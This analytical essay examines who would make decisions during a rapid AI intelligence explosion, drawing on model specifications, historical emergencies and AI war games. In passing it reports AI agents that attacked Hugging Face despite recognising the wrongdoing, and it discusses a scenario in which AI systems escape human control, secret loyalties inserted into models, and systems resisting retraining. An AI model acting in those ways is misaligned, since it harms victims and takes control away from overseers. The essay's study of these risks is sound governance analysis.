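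Model specifications already contain some rules of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules above instructions from business customers and users. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 goes further by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power, including Anthropic. It notes that such seizures have historically needed many people's help, and compares Claude's refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

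In practice, an AI system can veto an illegal order this way only if it recognises that the order is illegal, refuses to carry it out, and can't be replaced by a person or another system willing to obey.

Recognising an illegal order can be difficult. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his government claimed that the Constitution allowed it, and three of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed. An AI system ordered to carry out the seizure on the first day would have had to predict the Court's ruling or wait almost two months for it. Requiring systems to wait for a court gives the judges time, but it also delays orders that turn out to be lawful. A system that accepts the legal interpretation of the president's lawyers hardly limits him. And a leader who controls the legislature can change the law that the system follows.

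The agents that attacked Hugging Face show how far behaviour can depart from instructions. Most took part even though they recognised that the attack was wrong. A written specification states how developers intend a model to behave, but they still have to train the model to follow it and test whether it does.

Some members of a large group of human soldiers are also more likely to refuse an order than some members of a large group of robots running the same model. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse. If 1,000 robots run the same model in the same situation, and that model has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none of them will. Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices aren't fully independent, but they did not all learn their values in the same training run. Using models from several suppliers would restore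 some of that variety, provided the suppliers didn't copy one another's specifications.

A commander could also switch to another model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic let the Pentagon exclude the company partly because of what it had trained its model to refuse. A supplier whose systems refused only illegal orders would have had less to fear from a demand for "all lawful use", which is an advantage of the law-following approach. If the law required every supplier to build in the same refusals, officials would gain nothing by switching. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring government AI to follow the law and publishing its specifications. They also want other branches of government and ordinary citizens to have capable AI of their own to detect and contest unlawful uses.

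Thousands of people used to share power because each of them could refuse an order. Whoever writes the AI systems' specification gains much of that power, and most of the people affected might never know that anyone had made a choice. The power also takes effect at machine speed, because no one has to meet or sign anything when an order arrives.

That power is greatest inside the company. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says it also trains some models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the document. Customers can't remove a model's refusals, but an executive may be able to order a version without them. Forethought therefore recommends protecting models that lack such limits even from a company's senior executives, and training AI research systems to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into a model.

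Developers could instead make a system resist anyone who tried to remove its refusals. But a system that resists a corrupt executive might also resist an engineer correcting a dangerous fault, and it would then be an actor outside human control. Anthropic asks Claude to object openly and decline to take part, but not to undermine legitimate attempts to retrain it or shut it down. Claude's refusals therefore last only as long as the people in charge of its training choose to keep them, unless a law or an outside auditor can stop those people from removing them.

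## What do past emergencies and war games show about who decides?

Nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion, so evidence about who would make decisions during one has to come from other emergencies and war games. Researchers who study emergencies often start from the idea that threat and time pressure push decisions to a small group at the top. If this holds for AI, faster progress would shift power from staff, regulators and legislators to a chief executive or a president.

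### Does a crisis move decisions to the top?

The political scientist Charles Hermann put the idea into testable form in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008). He defined a crisis as an event that threatens an organisation's most important values, leaves little time to respond and takes its members by surprise. He proposed that such an event leads to a "contraction of authority", meaning that decisions move to a higher level, fewer people take part in them, or the same few people have to make more of them. He cited a study of the US State Department, which found that the more dangerous a problem was to American objectives, the more senior the official who had to approve the response.

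Hermann also expected leaders in a crisis to use fewer channels of communication. They would have more to decide while hearing from fewer people, and the remaining channels could become overloaded. In 1960, after an American U-2 spy plane came down in the Soviet Union, a small group around President Eisenhower agreed that the State Department would issue all public statements. The White House press secretary heard about this too late and announced that NASA would issue statements as well.

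Hermann's examples illustrate his propositions but don't test them. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton developed the idea in 1981 into the "threat-rigidity" thesis, which holds that organisations under threat tighten control and that their dominant members' views prevail more easily. The psychologists Driskell and Salas call the centralisation of authority under stress one of the most frequently cited propositions in research on organisations. But in their own experiment, both high- and low-status people became more willing to take a partner's advice under stress, which suggests that stress doesn't always make leaders less open to advice.

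It is also unclear which members dominate. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* (Xue, 2022) reports experiments with three-person teams that tested whether power concentrates in the leader or the expert. At an AI company, the first would mean a chief executive taking over the laboratory, and the second would mean a head of research telling the chief executive what to do.

The most detailed challenge to the idea comes from Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin, in a 1993 paper from the same collection. They accept that a head of government and a few advisers make the main decisions in many international confrontations, but domestic emergencies are often different. In December 1975, South Moluccan gunmen seized a Dutch train and killed two hostages. Two days into that siege, others seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The national crisis centre could not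 cope with both, so Amsterdam's mayor took a leading part in handling the second siege, although the official plans put central government in charge of responding to terrorism.

Authority can also move to people at the scene because they understand the problem better. After an explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, some flight managers still hoped to land on the Moon, but the astronauts had felt the jolt and better understood the damage. Ground control gradually gave them a larger role in getting the craft home. In 1989, a crowd that had heard a muddled television announcement about travel rules gathered at the Berlin Wall, and East German border guards opened it without waiting for a decision from their superiors.

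Sometimes nobody makes the decision. Before the 1985 European Cup final at the Heysel stadium in Brussels, Belgian police officers saw violence building between rival fans. They couldn't reach their commander, and the chain of command did not allow them to contact anyone above him. The fighting set off a panic in which 39 people died.

't Hart and colleagues suggest that who decides in an emergency depends on how much time people think they have, whether the organisation was hierarchical or flexible beforehand, and whether one looks at its leaders or at the people dealing with events directly. The table simplifies their eight hypotheses.

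| Time pressure | Organisation before the crisis | What leaders do | What people on the spot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hierarchical | Centralise further | Freeze |
| High | Flexible | Delegate informally, or avoid responsibility | Act on their own judgement |
| Low | Hierarchical | Centralise while agencies compete | Follow existing plans while agencies compete |
| Low | Flexible | Delegate formally while agencies compete | Respond in varied ways while agencies compete |

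If the US government is hierarchical and a frontier company is flexible, then according to the table they would respond differently to the same fast-moving AI emergency. The White House would take decisions away from its agencies, whose officials would wait for orders, while engineers at the company would act without asking permission. The president might be deciding whether to warn China on the same day that an engineer decides whether to stop a training run.

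However, the paper counts only minutes or hours as high time pressure. On this scale, even a three-month intelligence explosion would be slow, apart from short episodes such as a cyberattack by AI agents, so rivalry between agencies should persist through most of it. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* finds that presidents have the most power when they set the agenda and choose between options. It also finds that bureaucratic politics weakens in a crisis but still best explains how officials formulate those options. This could limit a president, who might choose freely between three responses to an AI company but never hear about a fourth that his advisers had ruled out.

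Leaders can also delegate before a crisis begins. American planners feared that a Soviet strike on Washington could kill everyone with the authority to order a nuclear response, so presidents since Eisenhower have authorised some military commanders to retaliate in that situation. An AI company could authorise its night staff to shut down a model without consulting anyone. If it hasn't, the staff may have to choose between breaking the rules and waiting, as the officers at Heysel did.

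### Four emergencies

Four well-known cases show how these patterns can combine.

| Case | Formal authority | Who had the information | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | President Truman | Project scientists on the weapon, officials and officers on the war | Officials and officers who planned to use it |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | President Truman | Scientists on both sides of the argument | Truman and the bomb's supporters |
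| US financial rescue, 2008 | The Federal Reserve over emergency loans, Congress over new spending | The failing firms and their bankers | The Federal Reserve at once, the Treasury after a delay |
| First months of COVID-19 in the UK | Ministers, and the devolved governments in their own nations | Hospitals, laboratories and scientific advisers | The prime minister and a small circle, after advice changed |

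Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb 13 days later. In May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb. Four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, served on its scientific panel. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

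Some of the project's scientists in Chicago disagreed. On 11 June seven of them, led by James Franck, completed the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. On 16 June the scientific panel advised that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

In July, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petitioners knew a lot about the weapon, but their only official route to the president was through General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and wanted to use the bomb. The petition did not reach Stimson's office until about 1 August, when Truman was still abroad, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before the attack on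 Hiroshima on 6 August. A faster route might not have changed the outcome, because the scientific panel knew as much about the bomb as the petitioners did and had advised the opposite.

Even Truman's part was limited. Groves later described it as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. Under a military order of 25 July, the air force was to drop the first bomb when the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Officers in the Pacific brought the second attack forward by two days because of the forecast, and bombed Nagasaki on 9 August without a new decision from Truman. The next day he ordered that nobody drop another without his express permission. His formal authority was the same as before, but his real authority was much greater because an attack now needed his consent, whereas previously it would go ahead unless he stopped it.

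Four years later, scientists who opposed a new weapon had excellent access to the government but still lost the argument. On 23 September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. American officials then debated whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, advised the Atomic Energy Commission on science. All eight members present at its October meeting opposed a crash programme, and six thought the United States should never build the weapon. The commission also opposed a crash programme, by three votes to two.

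But the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence disagreed with the committee and campaigned for the bomb, as did a dissenting commissioner, the military chiefs and the senator who led the congressional committee on atomic energy. Truman asked his secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman to advise him. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb. When they said yes, he ordered the work to proceed.

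Nobody at the time knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work, and the successful design came only in 1951, so the scientists' technical doubts were reasonable. But those doubts did not settle the question that mattered most to Truman. The scientists also had serious moral objections, but a president had no reason to treat physicists as the final authority on morality. Once the experts disagreed in public and in private, Truman could choose which of them to believe.

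Truman made this decision 130 days after announcing the Soviet test, so a lack of time hardly forced him to centralise it. The months of argument fit the table's prediction of rivalry under low time pressure. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, it would make more than three and a half years' worth of today's progress in 130 days.

In September 2008 the law largely determined who could act first. American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, was about to run out of cash. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, authorised a loan of up to $85 billion under a standing power from 1932 to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In return the government received a stake of nearly 80% in AIG, and the company's chief executive had to step down. AIG's directors had a few hours to accept these terms or let the company go bankrupt.

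Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wanted up to $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets from banks, but he needed Congress to authorise the money. On 20 September he sent it a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October. Thirteen days was extremely fast for a legislature, and Congress used the time to add oversight bodies and require that the money be released in stages. Yet the law was still broad enough for Paulson to spend the money first on bank shares instead of the mortgage assets he had proposed to buy.

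People who hold standing powers also have considerable freedom to decide when those powers apply. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy the day before the AIG loan. The same officials later said they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked enough collateral for a loan, though critics still dispute this. They rescued AIG even though no federal agency had a full picture of its risks, and the support it needed eventually grew to about $182 billion. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers by taking AIG's shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing. An appeals court overturned that ruling years after the rescue had ended.

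The British government had far more notice of COVID-19 than the US government had of AIG's collapse. Its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) began meeting about the virus in January 2020. SAGE could advise but not decide, and it worked with poor data because the country tested few people. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair an emergency committee meeting about the virus until 2 March.

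On 12 March the government chose not to ban large public events. The next day the Premier League suspended its football matches, because Arsenal's manager had tested positive. The league had no authority over public health, but it could suspend its own fixtures without waiting for ministers. That weekend a few advisers and officials in Downing Street warned Johnson that the existing plan would overwhelm hospitals. On 16 March researchers at Imperial College London published an estimate that this kind of plan could still lead to about 250,000 deaths, and the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. Johnson announced a full lockdown a week later.

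Parliament passed an emergency Coronavirus Act on 25 March, but the lockdown in England rested mainly on a public health law from 1984. The health secretary used the older law to issue regulations the next day, and Parliament approved them only in May. As with AIG, officials could act quickly because an earlier legislature had given them the power. In November 2025 a public inquiry concluded that locking down a week sooner might have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That estimate comes from a model and is uncertain, but the people at the top seem to have used their power too late.

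When a small group makes the decisions, the emergency itself can also incapacitate a key member. Johnson caught the virus and entered intensive care on 6 April, leaving Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab to stand in for him. Similarly, a company that lets only its chief executive approve a shutdown may be unable to order one if she is ill, asleep or cut off by a cyberattack.

### What carries over to AI?

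The clearest pattern in these cases is that people had an advantage when they could act under an existing order or law. Officers could bomb Nagasaki under an order from July 1945, the Federal Reserve could lend under a law from 1932, and British ministers could close businesses under a law from 1984. In an intelligence explosion, whoever started a training run would have the same advantage if the run continued unless somebody stopped it.

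The cases are less encouraging for experts who hope their technical knowledge will change a decision. Franck and Szilard lacked access to the president, but Oppenheimer's committee had access in 1949 and still lost the argument. Experts did better in Britain in 2020, when new evidence arrived, advisers inside government agreed that it was important, and ministers already wanted to prevent deaths. An AI researcher who discovers a fault in a model may have similar influence if her chief executive shares her goals. If they disagree about whether superintelligence is worth the risk, more information may not help her.

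Ownership is the biggest difference between the atomic bomb and AI. The government owned the bomb project, paid for the scientists' work and decided what they could publish. Private companies own the most capable American AI models, and Chan and colleagues report that these companies are investing a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Truman could start or stop a government programme with an order, but no president can start or stop an AI company's work as easily.

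AIG was private too, but it needed public money within hours. A frontier company that is making rapid progress and has investors to pay its bills can refuse terms that AIG had to accept. If the company could no longer pay for its data centres, the government might get control in exchange for a rescue, but the timing would depend on the company's finances and not on the danger of its models.

Outsiders may also find an intelligence explosion harder to detect than past emergencies. American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and British hospitals could count their Covid patients in 2020. An intelligence explosion might at first leave no such evidence outside the companies, and a government that has to wait for visible harm could respond later to AI than it did to the pandemic.

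These four cases are also a poor sample because they are famous, and emergencies become famous partly because they reach a president or prime minister. 't Hart and colleagues complain that many analysts are so interested in leaders that they overlook what people further down decide. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the captains of nearby ships organised the rescue themselves. The politicians and administrators who later gathered at a crisis centre mainly followed incoming information, dealt with the press and tried to manage the crowd of volunteers.

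Suppose people on the spot settle 90 out of 100 emergencies, and the other ten reach the head of government, who decides nine of them. Historians who study only those ten will conclude that heads of government decide 90% of emergencies, when the true share is 9%. These numbers are made up, but studies of emergencies at AI companies are likely to have the same bias. An engineer who shuts down a dangerous experiment before it spreads may prevent a crisis that would have reached the president, and few people will hear about it.

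Even so, the few emergencies that reach top leaders may have the largest consequences. Presidents' choices are the right ones to study for decisions about war or an agreement with China, but accidents at nuclear plants and in spacecraft may be better guides to decisions about what an AI system is allowed to do overnight.

### What do war games add?

War games can include things that history doesn't, such as AI systems that do most AI research. However, a game's designers choose which roles exist, what each player can do and what goes wrong. If the only players are ministers, ministers will make the decisions, and repeating the game won't show whether they would in reality.

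Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race between states, mainly the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years found that players often raced, then tried to reach international agreements, and struggled to make them hold. They also found that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, companies' interests conflicted with those of their governments, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

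State leaders and company leaders therefore shared most of the important decisions. This was partly a result of the game's design, which gives the main teams to states and developers. A regulator, a court or a group of employees could influence the outcome mainly by persuading one of those teams. The finding that agreements are fragile depends less on the list of roles, since the players could have kept their promises. But the rules still determine how easily a team can cheat and how much it gains. The evidence also comes from the facilitators' own experience of running the games, so it is useful for spotting patterns but weak for estimating how often they would occur.

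The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs a tabletop exercise in which players act for governments, companies and AI systems. One version starts with a US executive that is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect the real one to be. This executive leads an international agreement to pause. If the president ends such a game in control, that is weak evidence about how a less prepared president would do.

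In another game, a single AI system held nearly half of the world's computing power and was far ahead while its developer kept it from the public. The public later gained access to frontier models, but this made little difference to the outcome. The game fits the idea that internal deployment gives power to whoever controls the best system. But it is a single game, and it might have ended differently with someone else playing China. One player thought China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier.

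The group is best known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company automates its research. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, which depend on whether a joint committee of company and government representatives slows down the use of a suspicious AI system. If the committee presses ahead, AI systems escape human control. If it slows down, the government partly nationalises AI, and the company's chief executive becomes one of several people on a committee that controls superintelligence.

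The oversight committee is part of a fictional scenario, not an observed result. The group that wrote the scenario says it does not recommend either ending, and in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) it calls the concentration of power in the committee "less-than-desirable". The group also thinks a chief executive could plausibly become dictator of the world, which happens in neither ending. The scenario is useful for asking who would appoint such a committee, what its members would know and who could remove them. But agreement between the scenario and the group's games is weak support for either, because the games helped to shape the scenario and the same people designed both.

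The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, runs a larger series called Infinite Potential. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. They face an acute crisis that is also a sign of more advanced AI to come, and have to recommend what the US government should do. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours per run, that is 13 or 14 players each time.

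The series is designed so that senior officials make the decisions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a simulated National Security Advisor who leads the discussion. The president is not on the committee, so a game can end with a recommendation that a real president would ignore. If nobody plays a chief executive with her own interests, the group also can't discover that she has withheld a test result or moved her best researchers to another project.

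*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. An outcome with a 50% chance would occur in all four runs one time in 16, so seeing the same outcome in every run would not show that it was nearly certain. More runs would reduce this problem but not the bias from having only officials as participants.

The exercises are more informative about what officials would lack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, propose that the government develop ways to monitor the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, improve biological surveillance and early warning, and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Their playbooks describe how officials could use these tools in a crisis. Without them, officials in the game might still hold all the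 formal authority but have to rely on others to tell them what was happening.

Another set of exercises shows this dependence more directly. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers had the authority to respond but could not reliably test the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They were also reluctant to act against a company that the state had supported, because this would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset.

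In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards. This removed most of the influence the government had gained over FlowGPT's developer. The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and found international negotiations too slow to help.

All the players were Cabinet members, so the exercises don't show whether a Cabinet would take control from a company. The scenario also included the lack of independent testing and the arrival of the second model. But real officials working under those conditions still struggled to agree on what counted as a crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance and technical experts of their own. Public funding and contracts could also give a government ways to demand information before a crisis.

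War games seldom include roles for people outside governments and companies. One exception, the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, brought together 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. In the game, moves by great powers and shocks to food supplies repeatedly overrode their campaigns. Mass mobilisation did badly because governments worried about unrest while war threatened, and cracked down. The organisers wanted to test campaigning under fast AI progress and geopolitical stress, so they had partly assumed that great powers would matter. The result still suggests that campaigners who depend on public attention would have trouble getting it during a security crisis.

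A better test of who decides would keep the crisis the same and change the roles. In one group of runs, officials could question a company's chief executive, who could hide information. In another, an outside evaluator would see the company's test results, and in a third, the company's researchers could contact the government or refuse to work. If officials reached the same decision in all three, the extra roles would probably have little power over it. If the decision changed when a researcher could speak to officials directly, that would be an influence that games with only Cabinet members can't reveal.

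## Where would preparing people pay off?

The officials in the European exercises wanted their own technical experts, but a government that starts looking for experts during a crisis may not find them in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally for acting early. Political terms usually last years, chief executives tend to stay about as long, and finding a successor can take months or years. So whoever holds power when AI progress accelerates will probably still hold it when the important decisions arrive, and will decide partly based on what they already know and believe.

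The argument needs three premises:

1. People change posts slowly compared with the acceleration.
2. Those in post can't learn what they need once it has begun.
3. A different or better-informed person would decide differently.

If all three are true, the time to influence who holds these posts and what they know is before the acceleration starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that waiting makes this more difficult, because people who realise that AI could give them great power will work harder to keep it.

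### How slowly do people leave?

An acceleration that lasted a decade would span two or three US presidential elections, so the first premise fails in that case. It is more likely to hold in shorter accelerations. A new presidential term begins every four years, so a three-month acceleration that started on a random date would have about a 6% chance of including the start of a term, and a year-long one would have a 25% chance.

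People also leave between elections. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, followed 65 senior posts in the president's office during Trump's first term, and 92% changed hands at least once. If people had left at a steady rate, about 53% of the posts would have had the same holder after a year, and 85% after three months. Even with turnover this high, most of the people in these posts at the start of a three-month intelligence explosion would still be there at the end.

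A crisis could speed up departures, and replacing someone does not always take months. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it named the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive the same day. Two days later it replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. In May 2025 Trump removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who stayed on as secretary of state.

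But Murati and Rubio each already held a senior post in the organisation that appointed them. All four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force were working for the administration when Trump chose them. Leaders who need someone quickly tend to pick a person they know, so the pool of candidates may change slowly even when a particular post changes hands suddenly.

Outsiders do sometimes get decision-making roles. In May 2020 Boris Johnson asked Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, to lead Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. She reported directly to him, and her team ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The first patients received one that December. Bingham had spent decades learning how drug companies operate, so she needed little training. Her husband was a Treasury minister, which led critics to question how the government had chosen her.

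The second premise, that people can't learn in time, is weaker if AI can teach them. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. If a short conversation can change such firmly held beliefs, a good AI tutor might teach a minister a lot about training runs in a week.

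A minister with an AI tutor still has to trust the tutor and find time to learn. If AI cut a 400-hour course to 200 hours, a minister with five spare hours a week would need 40 weeks to finish it, and she would have fewer spare hours in a crisis. She may also accept only the advice that already appeals to her. AI tutors therefore seem most useful to people who start using them before they are busy.

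The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what another person would have done in the same role. Anthropic's voluntary delays suggest that executives have at least some choice.

### A simple model

Preparing someone pays off only if the role turns out to matter, the person gets the job in time, and the preparation improves the decision. Let p be the probability that the role has real authority when the decision comes, q the probability that the person is in post by then, and d the amount by which she raises the chance of a good decision. The value of preparing her is then

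p × q × d

The table applies this to three roles. All the inputs are invented, and d is 0.02 throughout, so a prepared person makes a good decision two percentage points more likely. The acceleration takes years in the slow case and months in the fast case.

| Role | Slow case: p, q | Value | Fast case: p, q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety lead | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.0030 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.0060 |
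| Security official | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.0032 | 0.5, 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| Legislative drafter | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.0008 |
| Legislative drafter, if the law passes beforehand | – | – | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.0032 |

The ranking of roles reverses between the slow and fast cases. Preparing the drafter is worth the most in the slow case, because the legislature has time to act. In the fast case it is worth the least, and preparing the safety lead is worth seven and a half times as much. Security officials gain some authority in the fast case, but the value of preparing one falls by half because few recruits would get through hiring and vetting in time.

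The drafter's fast-case value quadruples if her law passes before the acceleration, since officials can then use it without going back to the legislature. The safety lead's advantage over her shrinks to less than two to one. But she can't know that her bill will pass. If it has a one-in-three chance, her p averages 0.2 and her value is 0.0016, about the same as the security official's.

Nobody knows which case will happen. With these invented inputs, preparing the safety lead is the better choice if the chance of the fast case is above about 28%, or above about 42% if the drafter can count on her law passing early. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should therefore prefer to prepare the safety lead under either assumption. Under the second, though, the preference is slight, and modest changes to the inputs would reverse it.

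The model also supports a cheaper option than recruiting new people, which is to prepare those already in post. If officials rarely leave during a short explosion, the person already in the security post might have a q of 0.9. Preparing her would then be worth 0.009 in the fast case, more than any entry in the table. A briefing may do less good than years of training, but it would still match the safety lead's 0.006 if it were two-thirds as effective. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about slow turnover therefore also supports preparing current officials, including those one would not have chosen.

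Giving every role the same d is the model's most doubtful simplification. Stopping a runaway training run could matter far more than improving one clause of a bill, and someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled improves nothing. The value of q also depends on how many others are preparing for the same role. If 20 people prepare for one post, their average chance of holding it is at most 5%. A programme that trains many people for a few famous jobs could easily overstate its impact.

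### How hard is each role to enter?

Entry times differ enough to decide some of these comparisons. US federal agencies took about 100 days to fill a job in 2023, according to the Office of Personnel Management. Top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in early 2025, although some recruits can start with an interim clearance. An outsider who needed both could spend most of a year getting hired and cleared. The table shows the main differences, though its entry times for companies, congressional offices and evaluators are rough estimates.

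| Role | Time to enter | Clearance | How long people stay | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | Weeks to a few months | Seldom | The company can dismiss them or cut off their access at once | Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 staff in July 2026, only some of them in safety |
| Political appointee | Days for many White House jobs, often months if the Senate must confirm | Usual in security posts | In Trump's first term, 92% of 65 senior posts changed hands | About 4,000, of which about 1,300 need Senate confirmation |
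| Career official | About 100 days, plus any clearance | Usual in security posts | About 12 years on average | Around 2 million, few of them working on AI |
| Congressional aide | Days to weeks | Seldom | As long as one member wants them and keeps the seat | Up to 18 permanent staff per representative, or about 7,800 |
| Outside evaluator | Weeks to months, plus the company's consent | Depends on the work | As long as the agreement with the company lasts | Very few |

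Political appointees also need qualities that have little to do with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials choose their advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological agreement. In April 2025 Trump dismissed several National Security Council staff after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty to him, though he denied that she was the reason. An AI expert who has publicly criticised the president probably has a q close to zero for any post the president fills. Choosing advisers for their agreement also lowers d, because an adviser chosen this way is less likely to change the president's mind.

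Career officials have had more protection, but loyalty has started to matter for them too. In 2025 the personnel office began asking many applicants to write about how they would advance the president's priorities. It also proposed putting about 50,000 officials in policy roles into a new job category that would make them easier to dismiss. Scott Kupor, who heads the office, can change how agencies hire, so he could probably do more than most AI experts to get technical people into government.

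According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, government hiring procedures often reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. The paper recommends changing these procedures and paying more to experts in AI policy, hardware and information security. In December 2025, Kupor's office announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 engineers, who would join agencies for two years. A two-year term suits an intelligence explosion that starts soon, but engineers who arrived in 2026 would leave in 2028, and their successors would have to learn the job.

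Congress is easier to enter, and an unusual number of jobs there will open in January 2027, when the Democrats' new majorities will bring them most of the money for committee staff. A new chair can hire an aide within weeks, without a Senate vote and often without a security clearance. The aide could then help write subpoenas or revise the FRONTIER Act. But the aide depends entirely on one member, and the chance to influence a bill may come only once in a two-year Congress.

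Outside evaluators have a lot of influence for such a small group. Only three people carried out the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, and much of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from them. A fourth qualified investigator might have added a lot, but would have needed OpenAI's consent. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests an independent organisation that would test AI models for traits such as honesty and appropriate refusals, and hold developers to their own specifications. This work would need less permission, because the organisation could test any model available to the public, though not models that a company keeps to itself.

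Some of the most useful posts have no authority over AI companies. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the US and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available AI models, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Fixing this takes people who can approve the tools' security, negotiate confidentiality with suppliers and train staff. Agencies have made progress since, and the Pentagon opened an AI platform to its staff in December 2025, but its later order to remove Claude shows that this work has to continue.

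The model helps explain why such an official might matter. Suppose better AI tools raise d by a tenth, from 0.02 to 0.022, for each of 50 officials who face important decisions. The total gain in d is 0.1, as much as five prepared people would provide. These numbers are also invented. A tool that gave all 50 officials the same bad advice would do harm on the same scale.

### Staying near the openings

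Someone who wants one of these jobs has to decide whether to spend years qualifying for it. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who works at the Washington think tank IAPS, answered this question in an August 2026 post on planning a policy career before superintelligence. He thinks AI will probably be able to do all AI research in about four years, and puts the chance of this within one year at around 10%.

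He says ordinary career advice assumes that a person does a fairly steady amount of good each year for 30 years or more, so it makes sense to collect qualifications first and accept some unproductive years. If superintelligence is close, a few short periods could account for most of what a person ever achieves, and nobody can reliably predict when they will come. On these assumptions, a six-year doctorate seems "insane" to him. He advises people to prepare broadly, stay near where decisions are likely to come up, and remain free to move quickly.

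His model for this is March 2020. Some of the people who mattered most at the start of the pandemic had spent years writing plans that became useful. Others had no preparation, but were in a good position and reacted fast. He therefore recommends doing slow preparatory work now while keeping up the relationships that let people act in a crisis. He also suggests running many small experiments and reconsidering plans every few months, because an idea that officials ignored in March might interest them in August.

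The advice on doctorates depends heavily on the forecast. If there is an even chance of full automation within four years, and the annual chance stays constant, a student who starts a six-year doctorate today has about a 35% chance of finishing before full automation arrives. Ord's forecast is much wider. According to *Monday AI Radar 18*, his 80% range for the arrival of AGI, AI that can match people across most intellectual work, runs from 3 to 100 years. If the remaining 20% splits evenly between the two ends, AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving in under three years. Someone who accepts Ord's range has good reason to build skills that will still be useful in 2040.

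People can change strategies over time, and they don't all need to follow the same one. Those with existing expertise could take jobs close to decision-makers now, while students train for longer in case progress is slow. A community that sends everyone to Washington this year would have few experts left if the important decisions came in ten years.

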